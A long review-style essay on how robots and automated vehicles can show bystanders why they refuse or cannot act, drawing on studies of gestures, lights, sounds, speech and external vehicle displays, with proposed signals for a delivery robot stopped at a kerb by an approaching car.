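People readily understand a head shake as "no", but a robot's head shake may mean that it refuses an order or that it cannot carry it out. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, Han and Yanco (2020) analysed answers from 372 people who had watched a video online. In the video, someone tells a Baxter robot to hand over a cup. The cup is slightly out of the robot's reach, but the researchers did not tell viewers this. The robot does nothing, turns its head to the cup, or turns its head and repeatedly moves its arm towards the cup. Each behaviour was shown with and without a head shake, making six versions.

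Viewers wanted an explanation in all six cases. They took the head shake for disobedience. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed. When it moved its arm, they wanted to know why it kept doing so. Han, Phillips and Yanco (2021) report in *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations* that the main conclusions held when they repeated the experiment 15 months later with 366 people.

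Baxter's arm went towards the cup again and again, but nothing in the robot's posture showed that it was straining to reach further. This movement was closer to the repeated failure in Kwon and colleagues' study than to the acted-out attempt, so the confusion about the arm does not necessarily contradict their results.

The head shake made the robot look disobedient, which was the wrong signal for a robot meant to seem willing to comply. That impression may suit a robot that is refusing, so the same result is modest evidence that a head shake can convey "will not". But a head shake doesn't convey the reason, and viewers who don't know the reason may try to repair the robot. In Han and Yanco's analysis, 43 people wanted an explanation so that they could fix the robot, help it or have somebody else fix it. Another 21 wanted to know whether they should change their own behavior.

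In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024) repeated part of the experiment in person, with 24 people and a different robot. They left out the head shake because it had made the robot's behaviour seem more unexpected in the earlier study. Their robot failed to pick up blocks for four reasons, including that the block was too far away, that it was too wide, and that the robot had detected a block that did not exist. On a seven-point scale, people found the robot's behaviour about one point more unexpected when the block did not exist than when it was too far away or too wide. They could see that a block was distant or wide, but not what the robot had wrongly perceived. A bystander who cannot see the approaching car is in a similar position.

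Many delivery robots have no head to shake. If one swivelled its whole body from side to side instead, people might think it was looking for a way through, like the cleaning robot that turned its steering wheel both ways in front of the café queue.

### Pointing to the right piece, or to the danger

A handheld robot, a tool with its own sensors, motors and knowledge of the task, can refuse by pointing. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Mayol-Cuevas, 2022) describes one that helps its user lay red and black tiles in a pattern. The user carries the robot between the stacks and the board and chooses the order, while the robot places each tile precisely and keeps track of progress. If the user tries to pick up another black tile when the pattern needs no more of them, the robot declines and points to the red stack.

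The tool turns away from one stack and towards another, which redirects the user without blaming them. The movement doesn't show the reason, but the user can work it out by checking the pattern. A passer-by who didn't know the pattern would see only the tool turning. Mayol-Cuevas offers the case as an example of a graceful refusal and gives no figures for how users responded.

In a related experiment, another handheld robot frustrated users by overruling them for no visible reason. It predicted from their gaze where they wanted to put a tile, then deliberately put the tile in a different place that was equally correct. The researchers intended to frustrate users, because frustration was a sign that the prediction had been right.

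Other gestures give people feedback on what they have done. In *Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a small humanoid robot claps when its user adds the right ingredient to a meal and wags a finger when they add the wrong one, such as jam instead of honey. The wag comes straight after the mistake, so its meaning is easy to guess. A pedestrian who arrives beside a stationary robot has made no mistake and might take a wagging finger as a rebuke or an order to stay away.

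At a kerb, a robot could point either to an alternative, such as a safer crossing further along, or to the car that made it stop. Only pointing to the car shows why it stopped. None of these experiments had a robot point at a danger, but one difficulty is predictable. People cannot follow a pointing arm exactly, so they may not be able to tell which of several objects near its line the robot means. For example, a car 40 metres away and 3 metres out from the kerb line differs in direction by only about half a degree from a parked car 15 metres away and 1 metre out.

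This matters little if the moving car is in plain view, because a person who looks that way will notice it. But if a parked van hides the car, the robot will appear to be pointing at the van. A robot without arms could turn its whole body towards the car, but a wheeled robot that turns left may look as if it is about to drive left. It would have to turn and then stay still long enough to show that it is not about to drive that way.

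### Hesitation and fear

People hesitate when they are unsure, and also to settle who goes first. According to *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), earlier researchers recorded how people's hands slow down and stop when two people reach for the same object. The researchers then turned this pattern into a motion for a robot arm and tested whether observers could tell it from an abrupt stop.

In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of such movements. They showed 55 people four animations of a robot arm approaching an object and asked them to label the state each one expressed as confident, curious, hesitant, fearful, none or other.

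| Intended state | Movement | Chose the intended state | Most common alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Fast approach, one pause | 47 of 55 | Not reported |
| Curious | Looks at the object from different sides while approaching | 29 of 55 | Hesitant (13) |
| Hesitant | Slow approach, five pauses, three slow retreats of 5 cm | 34 of 55 | Fearful (14) |
| Fearful | Four pauses, one sudden retreat, shivering | 38 of 55 | Not reported |

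These scores probably overstate how recognizable the movements are. Participants saw all four together and could match some of the labels by elimination. Before seeing the labels, they described each robot in their own words, and the most common word for the hesitant one was "confused".

In a second test, the researchers changed one feature at a time. Adding retreats did the most to make the arm look hesitant. Fifty-four people found it more hesitant when it retreated five times than when it retreated once, and one person found the opposite. Longer pauses and a slower approach also made the arm look more hesitant, and made the fearful arm look more fearful.

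Hesitation is a poor way to signal refusal. A robot that edges towards the kerb and back again looks as if it might still go, even though it has already decided not to. People may also think it is confused and needs help, or that it is letting them go first.

The fearful movement fits a dangerous crossing better, since Bector and colleagues designed it to express that something unsafe might happen. But it does not show where the danger is, and someone walking up to a robot that suddenly recoils and shivers may think it is afraid of them. The arm in the animations kept facing its target, so the experiment did not test whether people would understand the fear better if the robot faced the threat.

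Both movements are also slow. The pauses alone total about 8 seconds for the hesitant arm and 5 seconds for the fearful one. A pedestrian 7 metres from the crossing would reach it before either movement had finished.

### Standing in the way

A robot can also use its body to keep someone away from a danger, which may work even if the person never learns the reason. In *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots*, Zapata, Pérez and colleagues (2024) programmed a wheeled robot without a loudspeaker to do this indoors. The robot guesses which object a person is walking towards and simulates their path, taking into account only the obstacles the person can see. If the simulated person bumps into something they had not seen, the robot simulates its own possible moves and, if it finds one that would make the person take a safe path, carries it out.

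In 167 simulated trials, the robot detected every dangerous path, but about 39% of its alarms were false. It took about three quarters of a second on average to find a response. Six people then used a joystick to steer a simulated walker from a viewpoint that hid a ball on the floor. All six avoided the ball once the robot came into view. Five other trials took place in a real room, which people crossed while reading a sheet of paper. They had been asked to ignore a backpack in their path. The robot drove up to the backpack every time. The walkers were surprised to varying degrees, but all continued to their destination.

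Neither test with people included a comparison without the robot, so the number of collisions it prevented is unknown. The results also don't show that anyone understood why it had moved. People tend to walk round a large object in front of them, so they could have avoided the backpack without knowing the robot's reason for moving.

Blocking someone's path would not be enough at a road. A delivery robot that stood between a walker and the crossing would cover only part of the kerb, and the walker might go round it into the traffic, much as the airport passengers went round the cleaning robot. To be useful there, blocking would have to make people stop and look. If false alarms were as frequent as in the simulation, the robot would also often obstruct people for no reason, including people in wheelchairs, who may have no room to pass.

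### What a guide dog's owner can feel

A guide dog that refuses to go on cannot explain why. A handler quoted in *System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot* (2022) said of holding a dog's harness that "if it stops, I would stop". Handlers then look for the reason. At a kerb, for example, a handler can reach forward with one foot and feel the edge.

In *See Spot Guide*, Hata, Trikasemsak and colleagues (2024) gave a four-legged robot a way to show why it had stopped at stairs. Before climbing, it lowered its rear and raised its front, which lifted the arm of the person holding its handle, and waited three seconds. Before going down, it tilted the other way. All 21 participants completed the route, but 20 of them were sighted and could see the stairs. One participant complained that they could not tell which direction the tilt meant on the way down, because the robot had to turn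 round first and the handle had turned in their hand.

The robot was announcing that it would go on, not refusing. It could not detect an unexpected danger such as a speeding car, and Hata and colleagues note that people could not learn from the handle why the robot was avoiding something. The handler also cannot feel for a car with a foot, as they can for a kerb.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models mathematically when a guide should disobey to keep its owner from harm. It assumes that dangers do not change over time, but at a crossing both the danger and the right moment to stop refusing depend on moving traffic. Once the danger has passed, the robot would need a clear way to withdraw its refusal. The simplest way is to set off again, which both the owner and the people nearby would notice.

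### "Cannot" or "will not"

A robot best shows that it is unable to act by visibly trying and being stopped by something, and that it has decided not to act by making no attempt while showing that it still works. Standing still shows neither. When the robot in Han and Yanco's study shook its head without reaching for the cup, viewers asked why it had disobeyed. The handheld robot shows that it still works by moving freely to another stack.

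The following movements apply this to a delivery robot at a kerb. They are suggestions, and nobody has tested them on bystanders.

| True cause | Movement | Mistake it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Kerb too high | Press the front wheels against the kerb, rock forwards and roll back, three times | Waiting for the robot to go by itself |
| Car coming | Roll back slightly, turn to face the car and stay still | Pushing the robot or stepping out |
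| No permission from the operator | Roll back slightly and stay still | Pushing the robot |

The first two would be hard to confuse, because one robot pushes towards the road and the other moves away from it. If both causes apply, the robot should make the movements in the same order as spoken reasons, with the car first.

The movement for missing permission is weaker because it is the second movement without the turn, and anyone who arrives after the robot has rolled back will miss it. The robot also cannot face or push against a missing permission, as it could an object in the street. To explain that it lacks the operator's permission, or to cite a traffic law, it would need words or a symbol that people already know.

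## Lights, sounds and speech on robots in public places

A robot that is waiting for its operator's permission has nothing to point at, so it needs an explicit signal to explain why it is standing still. Many robots already have coloured lights and a loudspeaker. Researchers have tested whether people understand signals from these without instruction, but mostly with messages such as "turning left" or "error". The closest message to a refusal they have tested is a robot's report that something is in its way.

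### Five messages on one robot

In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of signalling on the same wheeled service robot. One used only the strip of lights round its base. For the other, they mounted a small humanoid robot on top, a Nao, which could turn its head, point and speak.

The robot had five messages. To show that the robot was idle, the strip pulsed green or the Nao sat down. The table shows the other four messages, with the share of people who chose the answer the researchers counted as correct.

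| Message | Lights | Nao | Correct with lights | Correct with Nao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants attention | White, pulsing twice a second | Waves and says it needs assistance | 39% | 85% |
| Turning left | Yellow, sweeping along the strip | Turns its head, points and says "Turning left" | 33% | 77% |
| Error | Red, pulsing once a second | Shakes its head, crosses its arms and says something went wrong | 77% | 91% |
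| Path blocked | Red, pulsing once a second | Looks and points at the obstacle and asks people to clear it | 77% | 54% |

These figures combine 97 people who watched videos online and 139 visitors who saw the real robot at the Deutsches Museum in Munich. Overall, people chose correctly 65% of the time online and 35% of the time in the museum. Understanding of the lights fell more in the museum than understanding of the Nao did, although people understood the green idle light about equally well in both settings. The overall averages are lower than the table's figures would give even if nobody had recognised the idle signals, so they are better evidence that understanding fell than of how far it fell.

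The museum was still an easier setting than a pavement. Visitors stood in a screened-off area, knew they were there to interpret the robot, and heard a sound at the start and end of each message. A person walking past a delivery robot gets no such cue and would probably be worse at interpreting it.

The comparison also can't show whether the Nao's movements or its speech made the difference, because it usually moved and spoke together. The researchers tested it without speech only for the blocked path. Without speech, the share of people who chose "error" fell from 54% to 28%, and some took the gestures for a request for attention.

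### The same red for "blocked" and "broken"

A blocked robot works properly but is held up by something outside it, much like a robot that refuses to cross because of a car, while a robot with an error has a fault. Schreiter and colleagues used the same red pulse for both, but their study can't show whether people confuse the two, because "blocked" was not among the six possible answers. People could choose that the robot had tried to get attention, was operating normally, had communicated nothing, was about to turn, had reported an error or would keep moving forward.

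Someone who understood that the path was blocked therefore had to choose another answer, so the 77% who chose "error" when they saw the red light did not necessarily think the robot was broken. The Nao's lower score is just as hard to interpret. The robot asked people to clear the obstacle, so "tried to get attention" was a sensible answer, but the researchers counted it as wrong.

The only visible differences between the two red signals were the blocked robot's 45-degree turn and the manual forklift in front of it. Museum visitors could work out the problem from the forklift. At a kerb, the equivalent clue would be a car still 40 metres away.

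Other robots use red in the same way. Riener, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Communication*, reviewed ten studies of robot lights. All three studies with a light for a blocked robot used red, as did all three with a light for an error and all three with a light to discourage interaction. Most of these lights also blinked or pulsed. The review found no study that had tested these overlapping states together. In one of the studies, some people who saw a cleaning robot blink red rapidly thought it had an error, while others thought it was warning someone or patrolling. The difference between an error and a warning matters to a person at a kerb, who could ignore a broken robot but should heed a warning.

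Lights help people understand what a robot is doing when they have few explanations to choose from. Baraka and Veloso (2018), in *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights*, showed 42 people nine videos of an office robot that had stopped or was doing something unclear. The robot pulsed red when something blocked it and slowly flashed blue when it was waiting for a person to do something, such as press a lift button. For each video, participants chose one of four explanations. They were right 76% of the time with the lights on and 56% with them off.

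Neither red nor blue suits a refusal, because people who had learned the robot's colour code might see red at a kerb and clear a path into the road, or see blue and give the robot a push. Baraka and Veloso had also planned a progress bar that went from red to green, but changed it to green on dark blue after people confused its red with the signal for "blocked" during deployment.

People might interpret red and green lights differently in traffic. At a crossing, a pulsing green light for "working normally" could look like permission to walk. Red might make people stop, which would be the right response even if they misunderstood the reason. But about 8% of white men have trouble telling red from green, according to figures cited by Riener and colleagues, and red has more positive associations in Chinese culture.

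A light's meaning can also depend on earlier experience with the robot. At the University of Texas at Austin, people did not readily understand a robot's flashing turn signals until they had seen it signal and turn once. In *Unclogging Our Arteries*, Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) replaced the lights with an animated head on a screen that turned towards the side the robot was about to take. Each participant met the robot once in a narrow hallway. It signalled at a distance of 4 metres and changed course at 2.75 metres, too late for most people to react to the movement alone. The head turn was easier to interpret than the lights.

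### The case for motion

Fraune and Knepper, in *But Where Are You Going?!*, argue that motion matters most for robots that share a workplace with people. Their evidence comes from Amazon warehouses, where robots move carts among workers who do the same job. They combined five small studies:

- a focus group study with 24 workers;
- a shift in which one of the researchers moved carts, with no robots present;
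- walks around a robot with 16 participants;
- further walks and interviews with eight workers and three managers;
- sessions in which 20 people acted out encounters, some playing the robots.

The walks with 16 participants were meant to test lights as turn signals, and researchers often prompted people to discuss the lights. Even so, participants commented on motion twice as often as on safety and four times as often as on any other feature except the lights. Across the studies, workers asked for steady speeds, straight paths and no sudden reversing. The researcher who worked the shift found that people rarely used the voice and hand signals they had learned in training. Workers could usually tell from context where a colleague was going. For example, full pallet jacks went towards the loading docks.

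Workers also used motion to judge what a robot could do. After a robot stopped suddenly for no visible reason, one participant concluded that its brakes were good and that it could probably stop for a person. Fraune and Knepper point out that the participant had no information about whether the robot could detect people. Someone at a kerb who takes an unexplained stop as proof of good brakes and sensors may trust the robot more but still not notice the car it stopped for.

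The number of comments indicates what workers cared about but doesn't measure what they understood. Elsewhere in the studies, they asked for explicit signals, including blinkers, beeps, winking eyes and a sign showing the robot's destination. When participants played robots and met someone head-on, they waved or pretended to flash a blinker instead of using legible motion. Participants also wanted training. Fraune and Knepper had not yet tested the workers' suggestions, and only one researcher had sorted the comments into themes.

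Most of the groups suggested that a robot should stop briefly to show that it had noticed a person, but this could make refusals harder to understand. If people got used to that signal and a robot then stopped because of a car, they might think it was acknowledging them, or even inviting them to go first.

Words worked best in a direct comparison of ways a robot can signal what it will do. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and asked what it would do next. Depending on the video, the robot gave no signal, moved its body expressively, used lights, spoke or displayed text.

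| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

Body movement made people's predictions more accurate but slightly lowered their confidence, from 4.7 on a seven-point scale with no signal to 4.2. The test favoured words, however, because text such as "TURNING LEFT" almost matched one of the possible answers and the videos showed the display enlarged and in plain view. The researchers also had not optimised the movements, and they acknowledge that online videos may make explicit signals seem more effective than they are.

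Both findings can be true because they concern different needs. A warehouse worker passes robots all day and mostly needs to know where they will go. The robots' motion shows this continuously, and the worker can follow it without effort. Goyal and colleagues also found that motion helped even people who were too distracted to rate one robot strategy above another. A person beside a robot that refuses to cross needs to know the cause once and quickly, and motion can at best hint at it. The Amazon studies therefore support getting a robot's movement right before adding signals, but they don't show that movement can replace an explanation.

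### Horns and voices in the street

People may already associate a robot's sounds with something else. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week in each of two districts of Seoul, walking with commercial delivery robots during the robots' working hours. The robots rarely moved aside for people. Instead, they sounded a car horn or played a polite female voice saying, "Hello, I'm delivering. Let me pass by." Cheon and Shin noticed that the robots did this only when a person blocked the way, and made no sound for banners, boxes, dogs or other delivery robots.

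*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) reports the same pattern at its field sites. One robot honked repeatedly at someone who was handing out leaflets and looking at a phone, but silently went around a barking dog. A shop owner who had stood in front of a robot recalled that "it honked at me—it wanted me to move". The study describes these sounds as commands that clear a path for the robot, and calls the resulting expectation that people will give way "robot privilege".

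Cheon and Shin present their findings as partial because their main aim was to introduce a research method. Neither study tested what people thought the sounds meant, but regular passers-by have good reason to take a robot's horn as "get out of my way". If a delivery robot behind a pedestrian at a kerb honks because a car is coming, the pedestrian may step into the road to let the robot pass. A horn that is useful for clearing a pavement could therefore be one of the worst ways to signal a refusal.

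Speech avoids this ambiguity, but people interpret a sentence by its social context as well as its words. At the Paris museum, Pepper invited a visitor to tell it to stop dancing. When he did, it replied "I can't", which was literally true, but his group took it as a joke.

Rudaz and Licoppe found the incident among 200 recorded encounters, which they searched for bystanders explaining the robot's behaviour to whoever was talking to it. In another, Pepper explained its name and a girl laughed. The robot said "pardon?", which its software produced whenever it detected sound but no distinct words. The girl shouted that she hadn't said anything. The people with her treated the "pardon?" as a matter of manners. They told her that the robot had introduced itself and that she should do the same, so she gave her name.

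The researchers selected these cases because bystanders had made sense of odd behaviour, so the cases can't show how often that happens. They do show that a robot's explanation may reach people through someone else's interpretation. If a person at a kerb says that a robot is "just being polite", others may believe them. A short phrase from the robot, such as "car coming", is easy for bystanders to repeat to each other and makes them less likely to invent a reason.

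### "Car coming, I am waiting" in five channels

The next table compares how a robot could communicate the same refusal through each of five channels. Nobody has tested all five on refusals, so the entries combine evidence with judgement, except those on privacy, which are judgement alone.

| | Movement | Lights | Horn or tone | Speech | Text or icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal | Roll back slightly, turn to face the car, stay still | Pulse red on the side the car is coming from | Sound a short warning tone | "Car coming. I'm waiting." | "CAR COMING. WAITING", with an arrow |
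| What it can express | Not going, and perhaps a direction | A few states | Urgency | Cause, action and direction | Cause, action and direction |
| Range | As far as people can see the movement | Long, if the light is in view | Long, including people looking away | Short in traffic | Short, and only from the right side |
| Learning needed | Little for direction, more for cause | Much | Little for "look out", much for anything else | None for people who know the language | None for readers of the language, some for icons |
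| Noise | Adds almost none | Adds none | Adds a lot | Adds some, and traffic can drown it out | Adds none |
| Language | Not needed | Not needed, but colours vary by culture | Not needed | Needed | Needed for text |
| Privacy | Gives away little | Gives away little | Draws attention to people nearby | Everyone in earshot hears the reason | Only people who look can read it |

The spoken version is four words long, within the seven-word limit for a walker 7 metres away, provided the walker can hear it. In *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (2026), a study of vehicles that speak to pedestrians, seven participants said the voice was too quiet. Five of them could not hear it when the vehicle was at a distance, which could be 10 metres or more. If the same is true of robots, a robot that speaks earlier, from farther away, has time for more words,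 but fewer people will hear it. Participants also suggested a deeper voice, because people with high-frequency hearing loss may miss a high one.

Noise can also change what a message seems to mean. If a passing lorry drowns out "car coming", the walker hears only "I'm waiting", which sounds like "after you". "Car coming. I'm staying here" is one word longer but safer, because "I'm staying here" sounds less like an invitation.

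Making robots louder only partly solves the problem. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) warns that delivery robots using sirens or other loud sounds in a neighbourhood would create an unbearable cacophony. Tones need no translation, and *Familiar Acoustic Cues for Legible Service Robots* describes sound as more effective than light across cultures and languages. But a tone cannot tell bystanders that a car is the reason a robot refuses to move. In cities where crossings beep to tell blind people that they may walk, a robot's warning beep could even be mistaken for permission to walk.

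Text stays visible for as long as the danger lasts, but on a delivery robot it is only about knee-high. In *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), people with mobility disabilities favoured voice announcements. Some worried that text this low would be hard to read and take too much effort to understand quickly. One pointed out that a left-turn icon might leave people unsure who was supposed to move. The arrow in the table has the same problem, because it could show where the car is, where the robot is going or where the pedestrian should go.

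A robot can say "Car coming" to the whole street because it reveals nothing private. But if the robot refuses to open its compartment because someone has entered the wrong code, saying so aloud could make that person look like a thief. A small display facing them would be more discreet.

### When two signals are better than one

In Cohen and colleagues' videos, adding a second signal with the same meaning raised viewers' confidence in their predictions to about 6.1 out of 7, compared with a little over 5.5 for speech or text alone. Their predictions were no more accurate than with speech, text or lights alone. The extra confidence may help people act quickly when the robot is right, but they will also trust a false warning more, for example if the robot has mistaken a reflection for a car.

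That experiment leaves out one of the best reasons for duplicating a message, which is that people at a crossing cannot all receive it the same way. A deaf pedestrian can read "CAR COMING" and a blind one can hear it. Someone looking at a phone may notice only a sound, and someone across the road only a light. A second channel can therefore be worth having even if it doesn't help people who already understood the first.

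Signals with different content can also complement each other. *What Does a Meow Mean?* (2026) tested a cat-shaped companion robot that combined icons, sounds and light patterns. The icons worked better than the sounds, and people needed the icons to understand the robot's intent when it behaved unexpectedly. Understanding improved in a second round, but a bystander usually encounters the signals only once. On a delivery robot, a sound or movement could attract attention before words give the reason. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) used a waving flagpole to attract passers-by. Any opening tone should be short, since half a second of it takes as long as about one spoken word.

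Speech works well combined with turning to face the car, because each makes the other less ambiguous. "Car coming" doesn't indicate where the car is. Turning shows the direction, but without words it could look like the start of a manoeuvre, much as the head turn on Hart and colleagues' robot showed which side it was about to take. With the words, the turn is more likely to make a pedestrian look that way for a car.

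Some combinations work against each other:

- The robot says it is waiting but creeps forward, so people may expect it to cross.
- It says "car coming" while its light still pulses green for normal operation, which could look like a signal to walk.
- It explains the danger while blinking red as it would for a fault, so people may dismiss the warning as an error.
- It sounds the horn that usually means "let me pass" and then says it is staying.

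In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence dropped more when the robot's body contradicted a light, text or voice than when two of those explicit signals contradicted each other. Creeping forward may therefore reduce bystanders' confidence more than a badly chosen light does. Conflicting signals had a smaller effect than the researchers expected, and confidence did not fall below its level when the robot gave no signal. But the experiment measured people's predictions as they watched videos, and a small loss of confidence does not show whether anyone would have stepped off the kerb.

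Contradictions are likely when separate programs control the lights, the voice and the wheels. Baraka and Veloso's robot had a rule for choosing which message its light strip should show. If something blocked the robot while it was escorting a visitor, the strip showed "blocked" instead of the journey's progress. A delivery robot could apply a similar rule to all its channels, so that a refusal switches off the green light, silences the horn and stops the wheels before the robot speaks. When the car has gone, the robot should clear the text at once. Otherwise, anyone who arrives later would read "CAR COMING" beside an empty road and might not believe the next warning.

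## What external signals on automated vehicles can convey

A delivery robot has room for little more than a small display at knee height, but a car can carry large signals on its bumper, windscreen and roof. Researchers call this equipment an external human-machine interface (eHMI). Tran and colleagues reviewed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025, of which 424 concern pedestrians and 407 concern passenger cars. Lights are the most common design (163 publications), followed by displays (153), human-like features such as eyes or a smile (47), sound (44) and projections onto the road (37).

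Experiments with these signals mostly test whether people can tell that a car is giving way to them. A car that refuses to move must instead convey that it is staying still for some reason other than to let the pedestrian cross. Designers therefore have to be careful when applying the findings to refusals.

### "I am yielding" and "I am not moving"

A stationary car may be signalling that it is yielding or that it refuses to move, and people should draw different conclusions from each message. A yielding car has detected the pedestrian and will set off once they have crossed. A car that refuses to move may not have detected the pedestrian at all, and their crossing will not get it moving. Drivers behind a yielding car can expect to wait a few seconds, but they may need to find a way round one that refuses to move.

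The table shows how each type of signal could convey the two messages. The yielding signals come from researchers' tests or companies' proposals. The signals for "I am not moving" are untested suggestions.

| Type | "I am yielding" | "I am not moving" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light band | Cyan band that pulses slowly | A pattern reserved for this message | People have to learn the code |
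| Display | "YIELDING", or a walking figure | "NOT MOVING" | Hard to read from far away; text needs a shared language |
| Projection | Zebra crossing or stop line on the road ahead | White bar across the lane, right at the bumper | Hard to see in bad weather or strong light |
| Sound | "I'm stopped" | "I'm not moving" | Traffic noise |

A refusing car can't use the walking figure or the zebra crossing, because both invite people to cross. "I'm stopped" is true of both a yielding car and a refusing one, so it doesn't distinguish them. "Not moving" is clearer, but people may take it as a promise that the car will stay still. The family in the Copenhagen footage stepped out in front of a stationary car just as it set off, and a display reading "NOT MOVING" until that moment would have made their mistake more likely. A car should show this message only if it also warns people before it moves,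 for example by changing the text to "ABOUT TO MOVE" several seconds earlier.

Light bands have no agreed code. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that used steady cyan in two opposite ways. In a video for focus groups, the band glowed steadily while the car was driving and went dark once it had stopped. In the later experiment, the band glowed steadily once the car had stopped. On Mercedes-Benz test cars, steady turquoise means automated driving is on, according to Automotive World. Someone who had learned one of these codes could mistake a moving car for one that was going to stay still.

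### What people take lights and beeps to mean

People also read several meanings into the same signal when nobody has taught them what it means. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Messages Conveyed by Automated Vehicles*, showed 20 people ten signals on a car. In virtual reality, participants compared the signals in pairs and chose the one that better conveyed a given message. They then rated on a computer screen how well each signal conveyed each message, from 1 ("completely disagree") to 6 ("completely agree"). The table gives the average ratings for six signals. Fast pulses came twice a second and slow ones every two and a half seconds.

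| Signal | "I am giving way" | "I am in automated mode" | "I will start moving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light band, fast pulse | 4.58 | 4.20 | 4.25 |
| The same band with fast beeps | 4.57 | 3.08 | 5.38 |
| Fast beeps alone | 3.79 | 2.92 | 4.40 |
| Light band, slow pulse | 3.93 | 5.33 | 3.33 |
| Flashing headlights | 4.18 | 1.82 | 3.39 |
| Single lamp, slow pulse | 2.24 | 5.00 | 1.82 |

The fast-pulsing band scored well for both giving way and setting off, which call for opposite responses from a pedestrian. Adding beeps made it the best signal for setting off but hardly changed its rating for giving way. Lee and colleagues suggest that people took the fast signals to mean "be aware" or "I am about to change my behaviour". Such a signal would not tell a pedestrian which change is coming, and it would not suit a refusing car, which is not about to change anything.

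None of the three messages tested was "I am not moving". The slowly pulsing single lamp may come closest to conveying it, since people associated the lamp with automated driving but hardly at all with giving way or setting off. But it may have scored low on those two messages because a small lamp is easy to overlook. The evidence is thin, because a technical error left only 11 to 17 ratings for each of the lamp's three scores. Participants also judged the signals without any traffic situation, whereas on a road the car's braking would help people interpret them.

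### Whether a car's motion is enough

Some researchers think that cars don't need these signals. As Tran and colleagues summarise the dispute, critics argue that pedestrians already go by a vehicle's motion, so nothing needs to replace the missing driver. They also argue that signals would compete for people's limited attention, that people might come to rely on them too much, and that research has not been able to settle which of the many rival designs to use. Supporters reply that road users want signals, that signals can replace eye contact and correct misjudgements of a car's motion, and that they can convey things motion cannot, such as whether a car is driving itself. Even so, earlier reviews largely agree that motion is not always enough.

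Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, tested people in a situation where a car's motion is ambiguous. Thirty participants stood beside a single-lane road in virtual reality. Two cars approached from the right, three seconds apart, while others queued at a red light 34 metres to the left. Once the first car had passed, the second began to brake, and participants could cross in front of it if they felt comfortable. In 72 of each person's 90 trials, the second car gave way, stopping 3 metres short of them. In the other 18, it braked more gently and drove past to join the queue.

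The car gave no signal in a third of the trials, slowly pulsed a cyan band in another third, and flashed its headlights three times in the rest. British drivers often flash their headlights to give way, although this isn't an approved use under the Highway Code. The researchers didn't explain either signal to participants, and the car gave its signal whenever it braked, whether for the pedestrian or for the queue.

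Many participants set off at once, while the car was still more than 39 metres away and its motion gave little sign of what it would do. Others waited until it had almost stopped. The best test of whether participants could read the car's motion is therefore how often they started to cross between those two points. The table shows this share and the number of collisions when the car was joining the queue.

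| Signal | Car giving way | Car joining the queue | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 2 |
| Pulsing cyan band | 21% | 7% | 1 |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% | 11 |

When cars had no external signal, people crossed about twice as often in front of one that was giving way as in front of one that was not, so they could tell something from its braking. But many people could tell only late. When these cars were giving way, 35% of crossings began only once the car was within 6 metres or had stopped.

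The signal results add little to the supporters' case. The unfamiliar band made no significant difference. The flashing headlights made people more willing to cross in both situations. When a car joining the queue flashed its headlights, people were hit in about 6% of trials, compared with about 1% when the car had no signal. The experiment shows how much harm a familiar signal can do when it is wrong. It did not test the benefit of a signal that is always right, because the headlights flashed in both situations and so could not help people tell them apart.

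Five of the 29 people in the analysis had all 14 collisions, and the researchers had excluded a thirtieth person who was hit in 17 of the 18 trials in which the car did not give way. Thirteen of the collisions happened in the first two of the three blocks of trials. People seemed to learn with practice to rely less on the headlights, but a bystander who meets an automated car only once can't learn this way.

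The case for a signal is stronger when a car is already stopped. People in the experiment could compare how hard the car braked, but a taxi that has sat through several green lights gives them no braking to compare, and watching it for longer won't show them why it is there. A signal that came on only when a car unexpectedly stayed still would be off most of the time, so it would seldom distract people. But people would see it too rarely to learn what a coloured pattern meant, which is a reason to use words.

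Tran and colleagues suggest asking when, for whom and in what form cars need signals, rather than whether they need them at all. They cite the example of pedestrian crossings that use beeps, speech or vibration. When these were new in the mid-twentieth century, many people thought the ordinary lights were sufficient, and major American organisations representing blind people disagreed about whether the devices were needed. People later debated which crossings should have them and which signals they should use.

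### When two pedestrians both see "walk"

An external signal on an automated vehicle can describe the vehicle's own state or intent (an allocentric message, such as "Stopping") or instruct the person reading it (an egocentric message, such as "Walk"). Reviews of the field favour allocentric messages, even though pedestrians in some experiments preferred instructions. The main objection to instructions is that the same one may be right for one person and wrong for another who also sees it.

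Suppose an automated car stops for Ana, who is waiting at the kerb on its side of a two-way street, and displays "WALK". Ben, on the opposite kerb, can read it too. Each lane is 3.5 metres wide and takes 2.5 seconds to cross at normal walking speed. A second car, approaching at 50 km/h in the lane next to Ben, is 30 metres from the crossing and will reach it in 2.2 seconds. If Ana and Ben both start walking immediately, Ana reaches that lane just after the second car has passed, but Ben is still in it when the car arrives.

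"STOPPED" would be true for both Ana and Ben. Ana could infer that the lane in front of her is blocked to traffic. Ben could infer this only about the far lane, so he would still have a reason to check his own. The automated car could try to show "WALK" to Ana alone, but it would have to ensure that Ben could not see the signal. Only 13 of the 620 publications looked at whether a signal can address a particular person.

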